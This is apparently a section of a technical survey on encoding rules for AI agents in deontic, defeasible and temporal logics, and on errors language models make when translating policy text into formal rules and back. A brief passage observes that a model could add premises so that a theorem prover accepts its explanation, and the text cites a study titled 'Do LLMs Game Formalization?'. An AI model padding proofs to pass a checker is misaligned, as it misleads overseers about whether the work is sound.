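Dyadic deontic logic replaces the troublesome combination of O and → with a single two-place symbol, O(n | d), which means "given d, n is obligatory". A semantics that McNamara and Prakken credit to Bengt Hansson and David Lewis ranks situations, and O(n | d) is true if n holds in the best of the situations where d holds. In the example, the best situation has no disclosure and no notice, a disclosure with notice ranks lower, and a disclosure without notice is worst. This ranking makes the prohibition, the ban on false alarms and the duty to notify all true, and none of them follows from the others.

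The drawback is that O(n | d) and d do not yield On. An unconditional On would require notice in the best situations overall, and in those the agent has disclosed nothing. An auditor therefore cannot derive from the formulas that this agent, having disclosed this record, must now notify the customer. Adding that inference while keeping the step from O¬d to O¬n brings the contradiction back. Conditional duties also no longer carry over automatically to more specific cases. McNamara and Prakken's example is a duty to pass someone the salt on request, which lapses if the shaker contains poison. This allows exceptions, but a duty to notify after a disclosure then does not automatically cover a disclosure on a Sunday.

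José Carmo and Andrew Jones restore the missing inference by separating ideal from actual obligations. When the disclosure is a fixed fact but the agent can still choose whether to notify, their system yields an ideal obligation not to disclose and not to notify, and an actual obligation to notify. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it is unclear which obligation should guide action, since nobody can satisfy both. The division still seems useful for monitoring an agent, because a monitor could use the ideal obligation to record the breach and the actual one to decide what the agent should do next.

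### Exceptions and priorities

Defeasible deontic logic, the target language in the telecommunications study by Horner and colleagues, deals with exceptions directly. A rule has a label, conditions and a conclusion, and the conclusion may carry [O], [F] or [P] for obligatory, forbidden or permitted. A superiority relation, written >, settles which of two conflicting rules prevails. The example becomes:

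- r1: record ⇒ [F] disclose
- r2: record, consent ⇒ [P] disclose
- r3: record, order ⇒ [P] disclose
- r4: disclose ⇒ [O] notifyWithin24h
- r2 > r1 and r3 > r1

To prove a conclusion, the program needs a rule that supports it and whose conditions hold. For every rule with the opposite conclusion, it must also show that the rule's conditions fail or defeat the rule with a superior one. If the customer has consented, r1 and r2 both apply, r2 is superior, and disclosure is permitted. With neither consent nor an order, only r1 applies, so disclosure is forbidden. If the encoder omits the line that makes r2 superior, r1 and r2 block each other, and the program reaches no conclusion about a disclosure with consent.

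An encoder who later finds another exception, such as one for medical emergencies, adds one rule and one priority without changing r1. Horner and colleagues marked it as an error when a language model added the absence of each exception to a prohibition's conditions, because the permissions already covered those exceptions.

This basic form of the logic handles the deadline less well, because "notifyWithin24h" is just a name, like the experts' "resolvable15Days", and the program cannot work out from timestamps whether it is true. Comparing two formalisations is also harder, because a defeasible rule is not a formula that is true or false in each situation. The SMT test for equivalence therefore does not apply directly, and one has to compare the conclusions that the two sets of rules yield from the same facts.

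Defeasible reasoning can also resolve Chisholm's problem. McNamara and Prakken describe Donald Nute's proposal that the step from O¬d to O¬n holds only until there is evidence that the agent has broken the prohibition. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) requires obligations derived from its rules to be consistent with the facts. In the example, this requirement would stop the program from deriving O¬d once the agent has disclosed, so the company would need some other record that the disclosure was a breach.

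### Permission and silence

In the defeasible version, the program can conclude [P] disclose only if some rule grants that permission. In standard deontic logic, Pp means only that there is no obligation to the contrary. Ordinary language can express both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "You may park here for one hour", which grants a permission when an authority says it and reports one when a passer-by does.

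The difference matters when a policy does not cover an action. The example rule does not cover whether an agent may use records to compile anonymous statistics. Von Wright noted in 1968 that a system of rules may leave such gaps, where an action is not commanded, forbidden or explicitly permitted. But standard deontic logic has a theorem that every action is obligatory, forbidden or optional, so no formula can express that the company has not decided.

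Other languages fill the gap with a default. *A Normal Form for Representing Legal Norms and its Visualisation* (Sasdelli, Steffes and colleagues, 2025) describes each norm by the conditions that violate it and treats everything else as permitted. Permissions appear only as exceptions that narrow a prohibition. For instance, German courts let drivers cross a solid line to pass an obstacle, although the written rule on solid lines has no such exception. This default is convenient for a self-driving car, which only has to avoid violations. Many access-control systems use the opposite default and refuse anything that no rule permits. Either default may be sensible, but it imposes a decision about the statistics that the company never made. Someone who later reads "permitted" in a log cannot tell whether anyone approved the action.

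### Deadlines

Temporal logic describes sequences of events. Its formulas are true or false of a whole history, and its symbols include "always" and "eventually". Ordinary linear temporal logic tracks the order of events but has no clock. "Eventually notify" would let the agent put off the notice for as long as it liked, so the deadline requires a version with time limits:

always (disclose → (consent ∨ order))

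always (disclose → notify within 24 hours)

If an agent has sent no notice five hours after a disclosure, a monitor cannot yet determine whether the agent will comply. It can report a breach once 24 hours pass without notice. The timed formula also requires consent to hold at the moment of disclosure, a detail the untimed formula left unclear, so consent that the customer withdrew before then does not count. An encoder who wants to accept earlier consent has to write a different formula.

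Time can also help with Chisholm's problem. Before the disclosure, the agent must neither disclose nor notify, and afterwards it must notify. McNamara and Prakken object that the new duty arises only once the agent has broken the prohibition or can no longer avoid breaking it. Chisholm's man may only have decided not to go, and he could still change his mind. The example rule avoids this problem because notice follows disclosure. A duty to warn customers an hour before an unauthorised disclosure would still face it if the agent could still cancel the disclosure. Timing also doesn't help with the rule about encrypted connections, because the breach and the damage control happen at the same time.

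Like the formula in the first section, these formulas have no symbol for "must" and only describe histories that comply. A single unauthorised disclosure makes the prohibition permanently false. If an encoder joins the two lines with "and", the result is false of every history that contains such a disclosure, whether or not the agent then notified the customer. Checking the lines separately keeps those two cases distinct. Guido Governatori argued in 2015 that linear temporal logic cannot express norms, and *Expressibility of norms in temporal logic* (2016) discusses that argument.

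### From "must" to "is"

First-order logic, which has predicates with arguments and the quantifiers "for every" and "there is", can also state the deadline: for every record r and time t, if the agent discloses r at t, there is a time u between t and t + 24 hours at which it notifies the customer. An SMT solver can do the arithmetic. But the source text requires the agent to notify the customer, and the formula states only that it does.

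This is harmless if the program tests a completed run against the formula, but dangerous if someone adds the formula to the solver's assumptions. Suppose the log shows a disclosure at nine on Monday but, because of a fault, contains no information about notices. A solver that assumes the rule will deduce that the agent notified the customer by nine on Tuesday, because the rule required it.

Encoders can avoid this by putting "must" into the name of a predicate. Sasdelli and colleagues give the example of a German rule for drivers who pass an obstacle by moving into the oncoming lane. Their first attempt ends in the predicate "Must_Allow_Pass_Through". To a solver, this is an arbitrary label, unconnected to whether the car lets anyone through. Likewise, "mustNotify" and "mustNotNotify" could both be true without contradiction. Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026) note in *Logic-Parametric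 Neuro-Symbolic NLI* that first-order logic cannot get from "you are obliged to submit the assignment" to "you are permitted to submit it" without an added axiom.

With a few such axioms, including one that counts an unfulfilled duty as a breach, this crude method works better than expected. It handles Chisholm's sentences because the solver has no built-in way to derive one obligation from another. If the rules cover all customers, they also stay independent of the facts, since disclosing one customer's record implies nothing about the others. But the encoder must remember to add each connection between duties that a deontic logic would supply.

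*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2025) translates obligations into constraints in answer set programming (ASP), a rule language whose solver searches for sets of facts that fit a program. Constraints exclude some of those sets. Gupta and colleagues argue that this translation resolves the classic paradoxes. O(q → p) and q → Op both become a constraint that excludes any situation where q holds and p cannot be shown. Chisholm's problem depends on the difference between these two forms. Gupta and colleagues explain that the only remaining difference is whether q is evaluated in the actual situation or in an ideal one. The constraint does not record this, so someone who translates it back into English cannot tell which form it came from.

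### Access policies and information models

Access-control policies are simpler still. They consist of rules that permit or forbid requests, and a gate applies them to each request in turn. The first sentence of the example fits well:

- permit disclose if consent
- permit disclose if order
- refuse every other disclosure

The second sentence does not fit at all. An agent that discloses a record and then does nothing makes no further request, so the gate has nothing to refuse. Some policy languages can attach an instruction to a permission, such as logging the access, but a notice due a day later requires a component that tracks time. The gate could at most block the agent's other calls until the agent sends the notice.

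McNamara and Prakken distinguish access rules that a system physically enforces from rules that users can break and the system only detects. They regard the second kind as genuine norms. Like the locked door in the first section, an access policy can stop people from doing something, but it cannot make them do something, such as write a letter.

Information models have the opposite strengths. The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), a web standard for terms of use, has separate entries for permissions, prohibitions and duties, so a file can record the modality of every clause. But Sileno and Marino, in *Testing Modelling Fitness of Normative Specification Languages for LLMs*, point out that ODRL is mainly a storage format and does not connect directly to a reasoning engine. They could therefore test translations into ODRL only by translating them back, as a later section describes. An ODRL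 file can state the duty to notify, but checking whether an agent complies requires a separate program that gives the entries precise consequences.

### Chains of "unless"

Rules for robots often have exceptions to their exceptions. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, translate such rules, called SLEEC rules after the initials of the five adjectives, into ordinary propositional logic. In their nursing-home example, when a user tells the robot to open the curtains, it should open them unless the user is undressed. In that case, it should not open them and should explain why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it should open them.

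Troquard and colleagues first define "A unless B" as ¬B → A, following the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. This leaves open whether A holds when B does. Many readers take "unless" to mean that exactly one of the two holds, but Troquard and colleagues reject that reading because a speaker can say "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" and add, without contradiction, that she may still attend remotely from Rome. For the example rule, their definition gives the weaker reading from the previous section, which leaves open whether consent makes a disclosure permissible. The phrase "in which case" introduces what holds if B is true, so "A unless B, in which case C" becomes (¬B → A) ∧ (B → C).

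To translate a whole chain, they treat each exception as modifying the clause before it and apply the definition repeatedly. The curtain rule becomes three formulas:

- ask ∧ dressed → mustOpen
- ask ∧ ¬dressed ∧ ¬distressed → mustNotOpen ∧ mustExplain
- ask ∧ ¬dressed ∧ distressed → mustOpen

In a footnote, Troquard and colleagues mention another way to place the brackets, in which each exception modifies everything before it. In the curtain example, the two bracketings are equivalent, because a distressed user gets open curtains either way. They give different results if the last clause is changed to "in which case the robot calls a nurse". The English wording is compatible with both, but for a user who is dressed and highly distressed, the paper's bracketing makes the robot open the curtains, while the alternative makes it call a nurse.

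Even with the brackets fixed, the target language affects what the robot does. Besides the logical formulas, Troquard and colleagues wrote versions in ASP and Prolog, where "not" means that the program cannot show something. These versions represent an undressed user by leaving out the fact that the user is dressed. If a sensor fails, they therefore treat the user as undressed, and the robot keeps the curtains closed and gives an explanation if the user is not highly distressed. The propositional formulas imply no duty toward that user until the robot knows whether the user is dressed. Treating missing facts as false would be riskier in a rule that allows disclosure unless the customer has objected, because if the record of an objection were lost, the program would act as if the customer had not objected.

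Troquard and colleagues argue that propositional logic is enough for rules of this kind, and it seems to be enough for deciding what the robot should do at a given moment. But "mustOpen" and "mustNotOpen" are separate variables, so if another rule made both true, the solver would find no conflict unless the encoder had added a formula stating that they can't both be true.

### Choosing a logic

Farjami and colleagues tested how much the choice of logic matters when language models translate. They used 103 problems, 47 of them based on reasoning patterns typical of bioethics. Each had a premise, a conclusion and an explanation of why the conclusion follows. A model translated all three into one of four logics: first-order logic, standard deontic logic, a dyadic logic based on ranked situations, or Carmo and Jones's system. A theorem prover then tried to derive the conclusion. If the prover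 failed, the model could revise the explanation up to three times.

GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, did best with standard deontic logic, where the prover accepted 80 of the 103 explanations (77.67%). First-order logic produced fewer syntax errors than the dyadic logics but also fewer accepted explanations. First-order logic did best on commonsense problems, while the deontic logics did better on bioethics and on reasoning about what is obligatory or permitted.

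The score does not establish that standard deontic logic is the most faithful target. It measures how often the model found an explanation that the prover accepts, and the model could add premises to make an explanation pass. In one problem, a patient confused by fever refuses a life-saving treatment. The model's revision for standard deontic logic added, in effect, that one ought to treat when the benefit is the main consideration and the reason against treatment no longer counts, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Also, none of the five problem categories dealt specifically with duties that arise from a breach, where standard deontic logic is known to fail.

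The results support choosing a logic to suit the rules, and Sileno and Marino list thirteen frameworks for norms and contracts from roughly the last decade. Sasdelli and colleagues warn that combining formalisms can introduce unnoticed errors because they differ in what they can express. They describe how a traffic rule passes from lawyers to logicians to engineers, often through more than one formalism. If one step in that process were a permit/forbid policy, the example's duty to notify would be missing from every later version.

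## Errors in turning text into formal rules

After a company has decided what its rule means and chosen a logic that can express it, a translator, often a language model, still has to write the formal rules. We can use the defeasible version of the previous section's example as the correct translation. Rule r1 forbids disclosure, r2 permits it with the customer's consent, r3 permits it with a court order, r4 requires notice within 24 hours of any disclosure, and r2 and r3 take priority over r1. A draft can differ from this version in many ways, most of which produce rules that look reasonable when read one at a time.

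### Five steps from text to rules

The translator first divides the document into passages. Models tend to lose details when a passage is long, and single articles of the Australian telecommunications code run to four or five pages. Horner and colleagues therefore had DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, divide the text and give each item in a list of more than two its own passage. But very short passages lack context. If the two sentences of the example rule are in separate passages, whoever formalises "If it discloses a record" can't tell who "it" is, or that the sentence follows a prohibition.

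Some systems also discard text at this stage. *PolicyKG* (Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya, 2026) extracted 1,663 sentences from five policy documents of the Asian Institute of Technology in Thailand and kept the 461 that contained typical markers of a norm. Such a filter can miss duties written in the plain present tense, such as "the agent notifies the customer within 24 hours".

The translator then chooses predicates for each passage, using a schema if one exists. For the first sentence of the example, it should choose "record", "disclose", "consent" and "order", and describe each one. The usual errors are giving a second name to something that already has one and writing a description that is too broad or too narrow.

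Next, the translator sorts the predicates into conditions and conclusions and gives each conclusion a modality. In the example, "unless" has to become an exception and "or" two separate permissions. A mistake here changes what the agent may do, even if every predicate is right.

In the fourth step, the translator writes this structure in the grammar of the formal language. Given an early version of Horner and colleagues' prompt, a model produced a rule that in effect required any supplier who closes a complaint to close it. The researchers solved this by telling the models never to use a rule's conclusion as one of its conditions.

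Finally, the translator merges the rules from all the passages, removes duplicates, connects cross-references and sets priorities. Even if every rule is correct, the merged set can still be wrong, for instance if the priority of r2 over r1 is missing. Horner and colleagues left priorities out of their study because their passages seldom required them.

In one study, a single prompt told the model to define the predicates, work out the if-then structure, identify the modalities and then write the rules.

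### Common errors in the example rule

Each row of the table shows the correct version with one change. A minus sign means "not". In the last row, section 7 of the company's policy is assumed to define consent.

| Error | Draft | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped condition | r4 becomes disclose ⇒ [O] notify | The agent can send the notice a year later |
| "And" for "or" | r2 and r3 become record, consent, order ⇒ [P] disclose | Consent alone no longer permits disclosure |
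| Lost exception | r3 is missing | The agent may not obey a court order to disclose |
| Inverted exception | r2 becomes record, -consent ⇒ [P] disclose | The agent may disclose the records of customers who have not consented |
| Wrong modality | r2 becomes record, consent ⇒ [O] disclose | The agent must disclose the record of every customer who has consented |
| Added condition | r1 becomes record, -consent, -order ⇒ [F] disclose | The prohibition applies only if the program can show that there is neither consent nor an order |
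| One concept under two names | r4 requires notifyWithin24h, but the log records noticeSentIn24h | Every notice counts as missing |
| Missing cross-reference | r2 requires consentUnderSection7, but the rules for section 7 never establish it | Consent never permits disclosure |

The added condition repeats the exceptions, but it also changes when the prohibition applies. A defeasible rule applies only once the program has established all its conditions, including the negative ones. If the company's database has no entry about a customer's consent, the program cannot establish "-consent", and the prohibition does not protect that customer.

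Errors that make the agent too strict are easier to discover than errors that make it too lax. Customers will probably complain if they have consented and the agent still refuses, but they may never learn that it wrongly disclosed their records, especially if the draft also left out the deadline for notifying them.

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) sorts errors into omission, mistranslation and fabrication. Most rows above show omissions or mistranslations. The terms that models invented for contracts in the study by Wang and colleagues are fabrications.

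### Scoring a draft

Horner and colleagues graded drafts with six questions. Q1 concerns the passage as a whole and asks whether the rules cover everything in the text. The other five concern each rule separately:

- Q2: Is the rule syntactically valid?
- Q3: Does it make sense as a reading of the text? This is a catch-all for invented content, "and" in place of "or", and similar faults.
- Q4: Are the modality and the negations right?
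- Q5: Are the conditions right?
- Q6: Do the predicates have clear names, and does the rule reuse existing ones where it should?

Redundant rules fail Q2 or Q3. A rule that fails one question automatically fails all the later ones. The score of a passage is

S = m × (average over its rules of q / 5)

where q is the number of questions from Q2 to Q6 that a rule passes, and m is 1 if the rules are complete and 0.5 if they are not. The overall score is the average over all passages. A stricter version, S*, gives a passage 1 if S = 1 and 0 otherwise.

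Completeness has its own question because a model could otherwise score well by formalising only the easy parts. One clause of the Australian code says that a supplier must close a complaint only with the consumer's consent or if it has complied with certain other clauses. One draft contained four rules, each permitting the supplier to close a complaint under one of these conditions. All four are accurate, but the draft lacks the default prohibition:

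complaint(X) ⇒ [O] -closeComplaint(X)

The draft's permissions are exceptions to a prohibition that it omits, so a supplier can close any complaint at any time without breaking a rule. If all four rules pass Q2 to Q6, the draft scores 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. A draft of the example rule's first sentence that contains r2 and r3 but not r1 has the same defect and gets the same score.

The scores do not measure how much harm an error could do. Suppose a draft of that sentence gets r1 and r3 right but turns r2 into an obligation to disclose. The faulty rule passes Q2 and Q3 but fails Q4, and therefore also Q5 and Q6, so it scores 2/5. The draft scores (1 + 1 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.8, although an agent that followed it would have to send out the record of every customer who had ever consented. S* gives both drafts zero, which is more useful to anyone who plans to enforce the rules.

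### Predicates that do not match

Horner and colleagues tested eight models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1, o3, o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, and DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. The models formalised 22 passages on complaints, for which experts had written 52 rules with 69 predicates. In the basic set-up, each model received one passage at a time, with instructions and three worked examples. The researchers also tried giving a model all the passages at once, fine-tuning GPT-4o on 44 passages from other parts of the code, and having one model choose the predicates and then another write the rules.

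The table compares the output with the experts' rules. A conclusion matches if some expert rule has a conclusion with the same meaning, and a whole rule matches if the conditions agree too. The figures come from the mid-2025 version of the paper. A later version uses stricter grading and adds a step that refines the rules.

| Set-up and model | Predicates written | Predicates matched | Rules written | Conclusions matched | Whole rules matched |
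|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One passage at a time, o3 | 93 | 58 | 57 | 44 | 36 |
| One passage at a time, o4-mini | 96 | 57 | 51 | 39 | 30 |
| One passage at a time, DeepSeek-R1 | 84 | 56 | 47 | 42 | 31 |
| One passage at a time, GPT-4o | 77 | 56 | 47 | 42 | 32 |
| All passages at once, o4-mini | 64 | 52 | 47 | 41 | 36 |
| All passages at once, DeepSeek-R1 | 58 | 50 | 31 | 27 | 23 |
| All passages at once, GPT-4o | 64 | 54 | 36 | 30 | 29 |
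| Fine-tuned GPT-4o, best setting | 71 | 57 | 45 | 41 | 36 |
| Two stages, DeepSeek-R1 then GPT-4o | 72 | 49 | 44 | 36 | 29 |

Models given one passage at a time wrote too many predicates because they used different names for the same thing. Giving them all the passages at once reduced this, and the number of fully matched rules from o4-mini rose from 30 to 36. However, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o then merged provisions that needed separate rules. In this set-up, 29 of GPT-4o's 36 rules were correct, but they covered only 56% of what the experts had written.

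Horner and colleagues found that giving a model a list of the names it had already used produced worse results than giving it no list. The model reused more names but often put them where they did not belong, and the researchers abandoned the idea. Adding all the earlier passages and answers to the prompt lowered the scores slightly. Fine-tuning improved results after one pass through the training passages but worsened them after that, as the model began to overfit. In the two-stage process, changing the model that wrote the rules made little difference, so the researchers concluded that most errors came from the choice of predicates.

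Cross-references failed in every set-up. For the clause on closing complaints, the models created suitable predicates such as "clause8.2.1.cComplied", but they never used that predicate when they formalised clause 8.2.1(c) itself. As a result, no rule could establish that the supplier had complied, and the exception in the rule base could not apply.

Kaewsawee and colleagues tested the obvious remedy, a fixed vocabulary. Their system lets the model write a formula using its own names, then maps those names onto a list. In 351 formulas for the university's policies, this raised the share of exact matches with the list from 50% to 87%. On 15 rules from the European Union's data protection regulation, mapping onto a new list raised the number of exact matches from 1 to 11. Retrieving the ten most similar names for each rule and showing them to the model produced 9 exact matches, but with so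 few rules the difference could easily be chance.

Checking a rule's predicate names against the schema's list shows only that the names exist. Suppose a company's schema has a predicate for the general consent that customers give when they open an account, but none for consent to a particular disclosure. A model that must choose from the list will probably pick the general one. The resulting rule uses only known names, but it lets the agent disclose almost any record.

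### Conditions that go missing

When the models in the Australian study worked on one passage at a time, 8 to 11 of their rules had the right conclusion but the wrong conditions, which is 18% to 26% of the rules with the right conclusion. These figures somewhat overstate the errors, because each expert rule could match only one of the model's rules. For one clause, the experts wrote three rules while the models typically wrote six that were more detailed, and the extra rules counted as mistakes.

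The examples that Kaewsawee and colleagues use to illustrate their system also lack conditions. Their pipeline turns each sentence into a logical formula and then into a check in SHACL (Shapes Constraint Language), a web standard for testing whether records have the properties they should. One of the sentences is "All students must pay tuition fees before each semester", and its formula is:

∀x (Student(x) → O(payFee(x)))

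The formula obliges every student to pay a fee but omits "before each semester". The SHACL version requires at least one payment on record, so a student who paid once, years ago, would pass the check in every later semester. Another sentence permits students to live off campus from their second semester, but its formula permits it from the start. Both formulas are well formed and have the right modality, though the paper may have simplified these examples for display.

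Mistral 7B Instruct wrote a well-formed formula for 351 of the 443 rules that the system had identified (79.2%). Of the 92 failures, 66 were very long sentences, sentences with several clauses, bulleted lists, or provisions joined by "and" or "or". The first author read all 92 and judged that each could be expressed in first-order logic, so the failures came from the model rather than from the limits of first-order logic.

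For these 92 rules, the system skips the formula and asks the model to write SHACL directly. Across all 443 rules, 401 of the final checks were syntactically valid. A demonstration dashboard for compliance officers skips the 42 invalid checks when it loads, so it does not test anyone against those rules.

The system records exceptions but does not apply them. For example, if the registrar may waive a course prerequisite, the system notes that one rule overrides another, but a later program would have to act on that note. Until such a program exists, a student with a valid waiver may be flagged as violating the prerequisite. The system produced 12 of these notes from the university's policies.

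### "Must", "may" and "should"

Kaewsawee and colleagues also tested how well Mistral, a small model from 2023, identifies modality. It labelled 86.9% of the 443 rules correctly, compared with 90.3% for logistic regression, a simple statistical method that used word counts and six markers of modality. Labelling every rule an obligation would have scored 69.5%, because 308 of them were obligations. The regression had an advantage over Mistral because it was trained on labelled rules from the same documents, while Mistral had only a general prompt.

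Mistral recognised 290 of 308 obligations and 46 of 60 prohibitions, but only 49 of 75 permissions, and it labelled 22 of the other permissions as obligations. Exceptions to a prohibition are usually permissions, so this error would turn r2 into a duty to disclose. The paper attributes the errors to the ambiguity of "may", which can grant permission or express a possibility. That would explain why a model might mistake a possibility for a permission, but it is a less convincing explanation for mistaking a permission for a duty. People also had trouble with the word. An audit changed 12 labels from permission to something else, two of them because the text said "may not".

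On 50 of the sentences, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, two slightly larger models from 2024, both scored 88%. Mistral scored 84%, but the difference is too small to be significant. The paper did not test a frontier model on this task.

Results were far worse on 200 lease clauses. Macro F1 combines precision and recall for each label and averages the results across labels; a perfect score is 1. Mistral's macro F1 fell from 0.810 on the university's rules to 0.370 on the leases, and its F1 for permissions was 0.038. Leases often grant permissions in the form "Tenant shall be entitled to", and Mistral treated "shall" as a sign of obligation. Kaewsawee and colleagues expect that a vocabulary list for leases would fix this. However, their regression scored only 0.360 in cross-validation on the lease clauses, even though it was trained on four fifths of them at a time, which suggests that the fix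 may not be so easy.

Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, studied this reliance on single words directly. They took 445 sentences from a dataset about duties and 445 from a dataset of everyday situations, and added "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to". People and GPT-4o rated how strongly sentences of each kind expressed an obligation, from 0 to 5. The average ratings were:

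| Sentences | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| About duties, with a modal word | 4.17 | 4.95 |
| About duties, without one | 3.11 | 0.30 |
| Everyday, with a modal word | 3.33 | 4.90 |
| Everyday, without one | 1.90 | 0.10 |

A modal word such as "must" raised people's ratings by 1 to 1.5 points and GPT-4o's by more than 4.5. In a yes-or-no version of the test, each of six models from 2024 found an obligation in at most 4% of the everyday sentences without a modal word. When the sentences had a modal word, GPT-4o found an obligation in 98% of them, GPT-4o mini in 96%, three other models in 86% to 89%, and Llama 3.1 8B in 54%. "Must" had a stronger effect than "should", and "have to" had the weakest.

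A model that translates a company's policy into formal rules can both add and omit rules. It might turn "Customers should allow two days for a reply", which is advice, into a duty for customers. It might leave out the prohibition "Records leave the company only with the customer's consent" because it has no modal word such as "must".

The size of the bias depends on the prompt. The basic prompt asked whether a sentence was "deontic", and one could fairly call any sentence with "must" deontic, even if it states no real duty. When Park and colleagues asked instead whether the sentence demanded compliance in all cases, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and a third model answered yes for almost none of the everyday sentences, with or without the modal word. Other models' answers still depended on the modal word. Adding two positive and two negative examples and a request to reason first also reduced the bias.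 The average share of everyday sentences that six models classified as obligations fell from 88% to 28%, while the share for genuine duties stayed at 95%.

In every set-up that Horner and colleagues compared with the experts' version, all the models' modality labels were correct. Their models were mostly far larger than Mistral, and their prompt treated modality as a separate step. They had also revised the prompt after an early version turned the permission to close a complaint into an obligation.

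Even so, one of the worked examples in their final prompt has a questionable modality. Its clause, much like the example rule, bars some suppliers from disclosing personal information about a complaint "except as required to manage a Complaint with the TIO" (the Telecommunications Industry Ombudsman) or with the consumer's express consent. In the worked answer, consent permits disclosure, but a request from the ombudsman makes it obligatory. The clause only lifts the prohibition. A duty to give the ombudsman information may well exist, but it would have to come from another provision. A model that learns from this example could treat a court order the same way and replace r3 with a duty to disclose.

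### Valid syntax and correct answers

Every faulty draft in the table of errors is valid in the formal language. A syntax check can show that a program can read a rule, but it does not compare the rule with the source text. Kaewsawee and colleagues report that all 351 checks built from formulas had the correct structure, but a fixed template produced them, so no other result was possible. Repeated runs on the same machine also gave identical output, which is useful for audits but means that a deadline dropped in one run will be dropped in every repeat.

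Running formal rules on test cases comes closer to checking whether they preserve the text's meaning. Kaewsawee and colleagues ran 69 of their checks on made-up records, some of which should pass and some fail. Precision was 0.977 and recall 0.778, so few of the checks' alarms were false, but they missed more than a fifth of the cases they should have caught. The same project produced the checks, the vocabulary and the test records, so a misreading of a policy could affect all three.

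Passing such tests is weak evidence that a formula is correct, because most situations do not expose a given error. In the propositional version of the example's first sentence, the "and" formula and the correct "or" formula agree in six of the eight possible situations. A tester who picks three different situations at random has a 36% chance of missing both of those where the formulas differ. With ten yes-or-no predicates there are 1,024 situations, and an error might affect only one. Dropping "within 24 hours" makes no difference in any test where the agent sends the notice at once or never sends it.

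*DeonticBench* (2026) tests models in this way on 6,232 tasks about rules such as airline baggage policies. Models can answer directly or translate the problem into a Prolog program and run it. On the difficult subset of the numerical tax questions, the best score was 44.4%, and more reasoning effort did not consistently help. A wrong answer can come from a bad translation of the rules or from a mistake about the facts of the case. Even a correct answer shows only that the program works for that case. For example, a translation that omits the fee for a third bag still gives the correct total for every passenger with two.

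Comparison with an expert's version has a different weakness because experts also make mistakes. Under another clause of the Australian code, a supplier must explain its internal procedures to consumers who are dissatisfied with the timeframes or who want their complaint treated as urgent. The experts formalised only the first condition. Some models included both, and the comparison counted their additional rules as errors. Horner and colleagues point out that only a court can say authoritatively which encoding is right.

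Another model can quickly compare the rules with the text, but it can miss small changes. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* used Claude Opus 4.5 as a judge. People rechecked 50 of its verdicts and found 6 where it had missed an error, such as one predicate used in place of another. The judge also rejected some formulas logically equivalent to the original.

Comparing two competing translations is a more systematic way to find good test questions. Vernie and Grabmair (2026) match up the parts of two formalisations of the same legal provision, use a solver to list the cases where the formalisations disagree, and put selected cases into words. For the "and" and "or" versions of the example, the list would contain exactly the two situations that a random test can miss.

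## Errors in turning formal rules back into text

Someone who knows the company's privacy obligations should approve the formal version of the example rule before an agent uses it. Few such people can read "record, consent ⇒ [P] disclose", so most need it in English. A customer who later asks which rule allowed the agent to disclose their record may need only one clear sentence. An auditor needs the whole rule set, with its priorities and exact deadlines, and needs to know where the program gets its facts.

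Because the agent follows the formula, a faulty back-translation misleads people about the agent's conduct without changing that conduct. It may lead the expert to reject or "correct" a formula that is right, or it may get a wrong formula approved because the sentence describes the rule the company wanted.

### Templates

The simplest way to turn a formula into text is to give each symbol a fixed phrase and join the phrases in the order of the formula. For example, `always (disclose → (consent ∨ order))` becomes "It is always the case that if disclose, then consent or order." The same formula always produces the same sentence, and a reader could rebuild the formula from it as long as the text also marks the brackets. But the sentences are awkward, and few people will read to the end of one produced from a formula with several nested conditions.

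Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions*, tried to make template output sound natural. In their test case, a robot shops for someone who wants glasses and a watch, but the robot can afford only one. It has two rules written in a temporal logic. The stronger rule forbids it to leave the store with anything it has not bought. The weaker rule tells it to leave with as many items as possible, with a penalty for each item left behind. When a user asks for its rules, the robot states the ban on stealing and adds "and I must leave the store while holding everything".

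Kasenberg and colleagues changed "as many as possible" to "everything" to avoid a more complex sentence. They also dropped the formula's "eventually", which English usually leaves implicit. Joining the two rules with "and" makes them seem equally important, although no number of items would justify stealing one. The robot mentions "more important rules" if someone asks why it did not take everything, but a person who only asks for the list of rules will not learn which one takes priority.

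The procedure can handle the first sentence of the example rule, which is equivalent to always ¬(disclose ∧ ¬consent ∧ ¬order). It moves the outer "not" to the front to negate the main verb, "disclose", and turns the other predicates into "which" clauses. If the designer has supplied the phrases "the customer has released" and "a court has demanded", the result is roughly "I must not disclose any record which the customer has not released and which a court has not demanded." This is correct, but readers have to work through three negatives to find the two exceptions. The procedure cannot express the duty to notify within 24 hours, because it accepts a temporal operator only at the front of a formula and the deadline needs another one inside. Kasenberg and colleagues doubt that every formula in their logic has a coherent English version.

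In the study, 89 people read transcripts of conversations with the robot. Some read the system's answers, some read literal renderings such as "For every thing, eventually leave the store and holding thing", and some read vague answers written by hand. Those who read the system's answers agreed more strongly that they understood what the robot was trying to communicate and how it made decisions. They also trusted the robot more than those who read the literal renderings. But participants only rated their own understanding, and the study did not test it. Someone who believed that the robot had an absolute duty to bring everything could still have given the top rating. *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (2019) describes a companion system in which users can also add and remove rules by talking to the agent, so a misleading rendering could lead someone to remove a rule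 they wanted.

### Controlled languages

A controlled language is a subset of English with a fixed grammar, in which every sentence has exactly one formal meaning. Attempto Controlled English, from the University of Zurich, translates into first-order logic. Logical English, which Robert Kowalski and others developed, translates into Prolog-like rules. A program can print a formula as such a sentence without losing any meaning, and people can read the sentence without training.

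Readers can misunderstand rules written in controlled English because they read them as ordinary English. In Attempto, a phrase starting with "with" modifies the verb, so "The agent notifies a customer with a complaint" means that the agent uses a complaint to notify the customer. In Logical English, as in Prolog, "it is not the case that the customer has objected" means only that the program cannot prove that the customer has objected.

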